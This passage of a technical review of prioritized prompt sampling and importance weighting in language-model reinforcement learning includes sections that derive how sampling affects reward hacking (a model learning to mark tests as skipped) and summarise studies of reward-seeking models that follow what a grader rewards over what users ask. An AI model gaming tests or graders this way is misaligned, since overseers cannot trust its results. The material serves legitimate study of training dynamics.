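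A model that loses variety on each prompt may still use different methods for different prompts. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies that the model encountered in pretraining.

Differences unrelated to correctness can grow in the same way. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a model that gets the same reward for completing a coding task whether it is happy or distressed. In its simulations, training can exaggerate whichever tendency the model started with.

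### Does favoring easier prompts shorten answers?

Fatemi suggests that slightly preferring prompts with pass rates above one half would shorten answers. The argument builds on Fatemi's earlier work, in which training on correct responses favored short solutions and training on incorrect ones produced long-winded answers. The effect comes from the form of the loss. For example, if training averages the loss over a response's tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, while a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly per token than a long one.

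A prompt that the model solves in six of eight attempts has the same priority (0.1875) as one it solves in two of eight, but supplies three times as many correct responses. Fatemi therefore proposes breaking such ties in favor of the easier prompt.

The argument has a gap when applied to GRPO, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75, for totals of +1.5 and −1.5. If only two are correct, the totals are the same. The easier prompt has more correct answers but puts no more total weight on them, so any shortening would have to come from something else, such as a difference in length between correct and wrong answers.

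Fatemi's experiment used the preference but did not test the idea. The scheduler added 0.0001 to the priority of problems with pass rates of at least one half. Near a pass rate of 0.75, this addition changes the priority as much as a 0.0002 change in the pass rate would, so it could rarely have affected which problem came next. Fatemi reports no answer lengths and no prioritized run without the preference.

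### Habits that come with correct answers

Soubki and colleagues tested how a model can pick up a bad habit from a reward that measures only correctness. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run consisted of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question, and they repeated every setting three times.

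They then gave each model 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, to see whether its answers changed with the hint. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect. Hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time were no better than random guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options.

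The Price equation matched the measured change in this habit to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the hint. But the calculation needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can only account for changes that have already happened.

Soubki and colleagues varied what the prompts contained and drew new questions at every update, but they did not select questions by pass rate, so the effect of selection has to be derived. Suppose the model follows the hint in half its answers and works out the rest itself, and the hint is right on half the questions. The table shows the effect of sampling questions in proportion to p(1 − p).

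| Model's accuracy without the hint | Priority if the hint is right | Priority if the hint is wrong | Share of practice with right hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.109 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.188 | 0.188 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.048 | 0.248 | 16% |

For a weak model, selection makes the hints look more reliable than they are and would strengthen the habit of following them. A strong model fails mainly when a hint misleads it, so selection gives it more practice at ignoring bad hints. The effect reverses at 50% accuracy, regardless of how often the model follows the hint. A sampler can therefore reinforce a shortcut early in training and weaken it later.

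### The course of a reward hack

Reward hacking is earning a high reward in an unintended way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to mark difficult software tests to be skipped.

The following account of how a hack develops is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the model can't solve a prompt honestly, but a hack always earns full reward. The measured pass rate is then the share of rollouts that use the hack.

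| Rollouts with the hack, of eight | Priority | Advantage of each hacked rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.109 | +0.875 |
| 4 | 0.250 | +0.500 |
| 7 | 0.109 | +0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Selection delays the model's discovery of the hack, because until then the prompt looks unsolvable and is rarely chosen. If the pool held 1,000 such prompts and the model would try the hack 1% of the time, the hack would take about 43,000 steps on average to appear on a given prompt at the rate Fatemi's scheduler retests unsolved problems. With uniform sampling of four prompts per step, it would take about 3,200.

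Once the hack appears, the prompt looks like a hard problem that the model is starting to solve. Its priority rises until half the rollouts use the hack. Once every rollout succeeds with the hack, the priority returns to 0 and the prompt leaves the pool, but the model has already learned the hack. Periodic retesting doesn't help, because the hack passes the retest too.

The same arithmetic applies to a wrong answer key that the model sometimes matches, but a hack can spread to more tasks. For example, a trick for skipping tests works on any task that has tests, including those the model could have solved without it.

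The formula at the start of this section roughly estimates the effect across a whole dataset. Suppose the model's honest solve rate is 0% on a third of the prompts, 50% on another third and 95% on the rest. The hack works on every prompt, and the model uses it equally often on each. The table compares the average push toward the hack under prioritized and uniform sampling, with the values again derived from the formula.

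| How often the model uses the hack | Change in the push from prioritizing by p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 1% | −13% |
| 10% | +10% |
| 50% | +45% |

While the hack is rare, the sampler mostly picks prompts that the model already solves half the time, where hacking brings a smaller advantage. As the hack becomes common, pass rates on the impossible prompts rise into the middle of the range, and these prompts come to make up most of the batches. Hacking has the largest advantage on them because honest attempts get no reward. A trainer could watch for this by reading the responses whenever the model suddenly starts to pass a prompt it has failed hundreds of times.

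To check the derivation, one would train a model twice on the same hackable tasks, once with prioritized sampling and once without, and count the hacks in each run.

### Models that aim for the reward

A model can learn a particular hack without learning anything about how it is graded. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency, in which behavior depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

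To measure the tendency, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the difference between the copies in how often they use the style. If a model uses it 90% of the time when the grader supposedly likes it and 20% when the grader supposedly doesn't, the gap is 70 percentage points.

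Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, but the gap stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. In two honesty tests, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected the late checkpoint's behavior much more than the early one's. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, and in the other it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

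To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase.

The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The replication was a course project, and Olmo 3 was trained differently from o3, so the finding is better evidence about Olmo than about o3.

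Neither study varied how the trainer chose tasks. The o3 checkpoints all come from a single run, so they can show that reward-seeking grew but not whether task selection contributed.

Theorists have predicted how the variety of training tasks affects which behaviours are reinforced. The blog post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which each rollout either reasons about the reward or relies on a skill specific to its environment. Practice improves whichever approach the rollout uses, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. If reasoning about the reward works better on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes dominant in the model once training is varied enough. The post includes simulations but no experiments on language models, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously.

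Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers verified the framework on several models and training setups, but that does not by itself support this prediction.

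Prompt selection could make training more or less varied. Fatemi's scheduler left most of its problems untried, while a sampler that keeps replacing mastered tasks would expose the model to more of the pool. Shifting training between kinds of task, such as from mathematics to programming, would probably matter more than choosing among mathematics problems. *Physics of RL* also reports much the same pattern with a curriculum of increasingly difficult environments, but gives no figures. A direct test would be to measure the grader gap in two runs that differ only in how they select tasks.

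## What do importance corrections achieve?

Importance weights in prioritized replay correct for uneven sampling. The term also refers to a correction for old rollouts, which solves a different problem.

### Two corrections with one name

Full correction for uneven sampling (β = 1) gives a weight of 1/5 to an example sampled five times as often as under uniform sampling. On average, this restores the mix of examples in the training set.

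The other correction is for rollouts that an older version of the model wrote. It weights each response by the importance ratio ρ introduced earlier, which is 2 if the current model is twice as likely as the older one to write that response. This restores the mix of responses the current model would give to a prompt, but it doesn't change how often the prompt comes up.

A trainer that selects prompts by priority and trains on the new rollouts immediately needs only the sampling correction. Uniform replay of stored rollouts needs only ρ. Prioritized replay of stored rollouts needs both, and the weights multiply. For example, a rollout that is sampled five times as often as under uniform sampling, and has become twice as likely under the current policy, has a weight of 1/5 × 2 = 0.4. Schaul and colleagues call the two corrections complementary and suggest that a priority could be the product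 of ρ and the TD error.

Neither correction updates the stored advantages, and Yoo and colleagues count stale advantages as a separate source of bias in their replay method. They also note that drawing rollouts individually breaks up the groups, so the replayed advantages may no longer sum to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 900 common prompts with a priority of 0.25 each and 100 rare prompts with a priority of 0.01 each, and the trainer samples in proportion to priority. The priorities add up to 226, and the rare prompts contribute 1 of that. Their share of the draws falls from 10% under uniform sampling to 0.44%.

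Full correction gives each rare prompt a weight of 22.6 and each common one 0.904. The rare prompts then supply 10% of the total weight again, so the expected update is right. The update from a single batch can still be far from the expected one. A batch of 128 contains no rare prompt 57% of the time, and when one appears, it counts as much as 25 common prompts. The effective sample size is about 33%, so if all the updates are similar in size, a batch of 128 carries as much information as 42 equally weighted draws.

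Weaker corrections give steadier updates but restore less of the original data mix. The table compares full correction with two weaker versions. One raises the importance weights to the power β = 0.4, the starting value in prioritized replay, and the other caps them at 5.

| Correction | Weight of a rare prompt | Rare prompts' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.44% | 100% |
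| β = 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.6% | 97% |
| Full, capped at 5 | 5 | 2.4% | 92% |
| Full | 22.6 | 10% | 33% |

Many implementations also divide the weights by the largest one. If they use the largest weight in the whole dataset, rare prompts get a weight of 1 and common ones 0.04, so the updates from common prompts are 25 times smaller than with no correction. The weights stay in the right proportion to each other, and a higher learning rate or an optimizer that rescales updates can make up for most of the lost speed.

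Dividing by the largest weight in the current batch weakens the correction more. Every common prompt gets a weight of 1 in the 57% of batches without a rare prompt, and 0.04 in the rest. Averaged over many batches, the rare prompts supply only 0.75% of the total weight, so this detail of the code removes nearly all of the correction.

### What weights can't restore

A weight can only enlarge an update that takes place, so it does nothing for a prompt that a filter has no chance of selecting. In a short run, prompts with a low chance of selection may also never come up. In the example, each rare prompt comes up about once in 177 batches, so about 24 of the 100 would never come up in 250 batches.

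In RLVR, importance weights also have no effect on unanimous groups. A prompt that the model fails 1% of the time has a priority p(1 − p) of about 0.01, and only 7.7% of its groups of eight contain a failure. The corrected sampler would therefore draw a useful group from the rare prompts about once every 23 batches and give it a weight of 22.6. Uniform sampling would draw about one per batch, with a weight of 1.

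The DPPO method in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) skips prompts at random, so every prompt keeps some chance of selection. It ranks prompts by the average size of their advantages when the model last attempted them. On each pass through the data, it skips each prompt in the lower half with a fixed probability, such as 0.9. At that probability, it gives the remaining lower-half prompts ten times the weight of those in the upper half. It treats rollouts with small advantages in a similar way. However, the training runs made only 15 passes, so a prompt that stays in the lower half has a 23% chance of being skipped on all 14 passes after the first.

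Even a perfect correction restores only the training set's original distribution, including its wrong labels. If 10% of the labels for a question are wrong, the model still learns to give the wrong answer a 10% probability.

The training mix may also differ from what users ask. A trainer who knows the mix in use can correct for this by weighting each kind of prompt by its share in use divided by its share of the draws. If rare prompts made up 30% of use, their weight would be 68 and the effective sample size would fall to about 5% of the number of draws. Weighting can't add a preference or a kind of behavior that the examples don't contain.

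Restoring the original training mix is sometimes the wrong aim. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a training set of handwritten digits, then tested on a balanced set. Sampling by the last recorded error, without importance weights, led to fewer mistakes than uniform sampling and came close to a version that multiplied the loss on the rare digits by 100. Full importance weights would have worked against this gain by restoring the imbalanced mix.

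### Does full correction leave any benefit?

Full correction gives the same expected update as uniform sampling, so any remaining advantage must come from less noise or better-behaved steps. Whether it reduces noise depends on how the size of a prompt's update relates to its priority. The table gives the average squared length of the weighted updates, derived for the worked example, with uniform sampling set to 1. Lower values mean less noise.

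| Length of a prompt's update | Corrected sampling, relative to uniform |
|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 3.07 |
| Proportional to the square root of its priority | 1.00 |
| Proportional to its priority | 0.91 |

For GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the middle row is probably the closest. The mean squared advantage is p(1 − p), so if rollout gradients have similar lengths and mostly unrelated directions, the squared length of the update is roughly proportional to the priority. The tie with uniform sampling then holds for any set of priorities. Sampling by the square root of p(1 − p) would be the least noisy choice, but only 6% better than uniform sampling in this example. By this rough calculation, a trainer who selects prompts by p(1 − p) and then corrects fully gains almost nothing over uniform sampling.

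Correction also cancels any deliberate change of goal. Full importance weights would turn the goal that Xiong and colleagues chose, the logarithm of the pass rate, back into the plain average pass rate. Yoo and colleagues leave their prioritized replay uncorrected for this reason. When the change is a side effect, the trainer may want to cancel it. Doing so would, for example, restore the value of raising a pass rate from 98% to 100%, which sampling by p(1 − p) nearly removes.

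Schaul and colleagues argue that importance weights help prevent updates from overshooting. A neural network's gradient is reliable only for small changes, so one large step on a surprising example can go too far. With prioritized sampling and importance weights, the agent instead takes many small steps on that example and recalculates the error each time.

Their Atari test of full correction fits this explanation. The corrected agent beat the uniform replay agent on average at the same step size. The test covered only the version of prioritized replay that ranks errors by size.

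In other settings described earlier, importance weights mostly prevented harm. They brought prioritized replay close to even sampling in Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's gambling task, and they kept selection by gradient norm from collapsing in Mindermann and colleagues' tests with wrong labels.

### Weights in large networks

In some networks, importance weights stop having any effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the network's predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to the share of test images it labeled as dogs.

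The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With extreme weights, this took more than 100 passes, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme. If an example's score is on the right side of the boundary by a large margin m, its cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by a weight of 22.6 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 22.6, or about 3.1. This makes a big difference when margins are around 3 and almost none when they are around 100.

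*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows formally that, for linear classifiers, the final boundary is the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

The argument applies to uneven sampling as well as to its correction, because giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times. If training lasts long enough for the weights to stop mattering, drawing some examples more often doesn't change the final boundary either, so there is no bias left to correct. Removing examples can change the boundary, however. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this. For a model that can fit all of its data, starvation may therefore do more lasting damage than uneven sampling.

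Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the problem comes from the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls as 1/m, rather than e^(−m), when the margin m is large. For the gradients of two examples with weights of 22.6 and 1 to balance, the first then needs a margin about 4.8 times as large (√22.6), however large the margins grow. On two image datasets with unbalanced classes or groups, the weights clearly helped with this loss but had little effect with cross-entropy. Test accuracy was up to 9 points higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

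Simpler methods can keep the weights effective. Stopping training early helped with both losses. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also a strong baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Weights should still matter in most post-training of language models, because developers usually make only a few passes through the data and reinforcement learning keeps producing new rollouts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) similarly notes that weights can still affect how well a model generalizes after a limited number of steps. Weights also keep their effect where the data conflict, as when labelers disagree about the same pair of responses, because no model can fit both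 labels. They are most likely to lose their effect in supervised fine-tuning or DPO with many passes over a small, consistent dataset. DPO's loss has the same exponential tail as cross-entropy, but none of these studies tested DPO.

### Tests in language-model training

Few experiments on language models compare training with and without the correction while keeping the sampler the same. The most direct comparison is in *Informed Masking* (Yu, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026), which studies diffusion language models. These models fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. In reinforcement learning, the trainer hides some tokens in a response and measures how well the model restores them.

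Yu and colleagues' sampler is more likely to hide tokens that are easy to infer from the rest of the response, so it favors low error. They compared this sampler, with and without importance weights, to uniform sampling on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model. The first column shows the probability that the sampler picks its most favored token first, divided by the same probability for its least favored token. In the Countdown task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

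| Strength of preference | MATH-500: uniform | MATH-500: no weights | MATH-500: weights | Countdown: uniform | Countdown: no weights | Countdown: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 60.6 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 60.6 | 63.3 | 63.0 |
| 7.4 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 60.6 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

Both versions beat uniform sampling at every strength, and neither was consistently better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from better-chosen training problems, not from a changed goal.

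The weights correct for how often the sampler hides each token, but not for which other tokens it hides at the same time, so the weighted objective still differs somewhat from that of uniform sampling. The sampler's preference is also mild compared with the 25-to-1 ratio in the worked example, and the result may not carry over to samplers that favor high error.

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* includes a smaller test on the text version of FrozenLake. Adding importance weights with β = 0.4 raised the best success rate from 0.266 to 0.281. The weighted version was still at 0.281 at the end of the run, while the others had declined. The paper interprets this as a gain in stability, but each version had only one run, so it could also be chance. Training without replay reached a higher best rate of 0.297.

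Yoo and colleagues did not test importance weights, but their uniform-replay run shows roughly what full correction would aim for. In their single runs, prioritization added 0.4 points of accuracy over uniform replay. Full correction would be expected to lose that gain, before counting any noise the weights add.

The scores for DPPO are harder to interpret. After training on MATH problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 36.8% on six mathematics benchmarks with DPPO, 35.1% with GRESO, which skips prompts without reweighting the rest, and 33.4% with plain GRPO. The gap between DPPO and GRESO may not come from reweighting alone, because the two methods also choose prompts differently and Zhu and colleagues report no run that removes only the weights.

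The published scores may also contain an error. On both AIME tests, each of the four methods compared has exactly the same score for the 4B model as for the 8B model. Without the AIME tests, DPPO's lead over GRESO is 0.4 points at 4B and disappears at 8B.

### Other remedies

Importance weights deal with only one of the problems that selection by error can cause. The alternatives repair different things.

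| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Each example's average influence | Prompts the sampler never draws, wrong labels | Known sampling probabilities above zero |
| Uniform share of every batch | Long gaps between visits, extreme weights | Much of the uneven sampling, wrong labels | Part of each batch |
| Fixed quotas | A group's share of every batch | Neglect within a group, wrong labels | A label for each group |
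| Reducible loss | Preference for wrong or random labels | Possible neglect of rare groups | Trusted data and a reference model |
| Retesting | Outdated priorities | Most rare failures | Additional rollouts |

Drawing part of each batch uniformly works especially well with weights. Suppose the trainer in the worked example draws 32 of the 128 prompts uniformly and the other 96 by priority. The chance that a batch contains no rare prompt falls from 57% to 2%. Rare prompts still make up only 2.8% of the draws, but full correction brings their influence back to 10%. The largest weight is then 3.5 instead of 22.6, and the effective sample size is 84% instead of 33%. In general, if a quarter of the draws are uniform, no weight can exceed 4. The drawback is that a quarter of the batch no longer follows the priorities.

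Quotas give more control if the trainer can identify the rare prompts. Reserving 13 places in every batch of 128 would guarantee those prompts about 10% of the draws without large weights. The trainer can also set the quota to match expected use, or set it higher for a group where failures are more serious.

Of these remedies, only reducible loss is designed to distinguish wrong labels from hard examples, but it isn't designed to preserve the training mix. Combining it with quotas would protect groups that the trainer has identified, if the trusted data include enough examples of each.

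To ensure that every example is eventually retested, Schaul and colleagues suggest adding a bonus to its priority that grows with the time since its last replay. Whenever the trainer records a new priority, it subtracts an amount proportional to the current step number. This leaves older entries relatively higher without updating the whole memory. The bookkeeping adds almost no computation, but in reinforcement learning on language models, each retest still requires a new group of rollouts.
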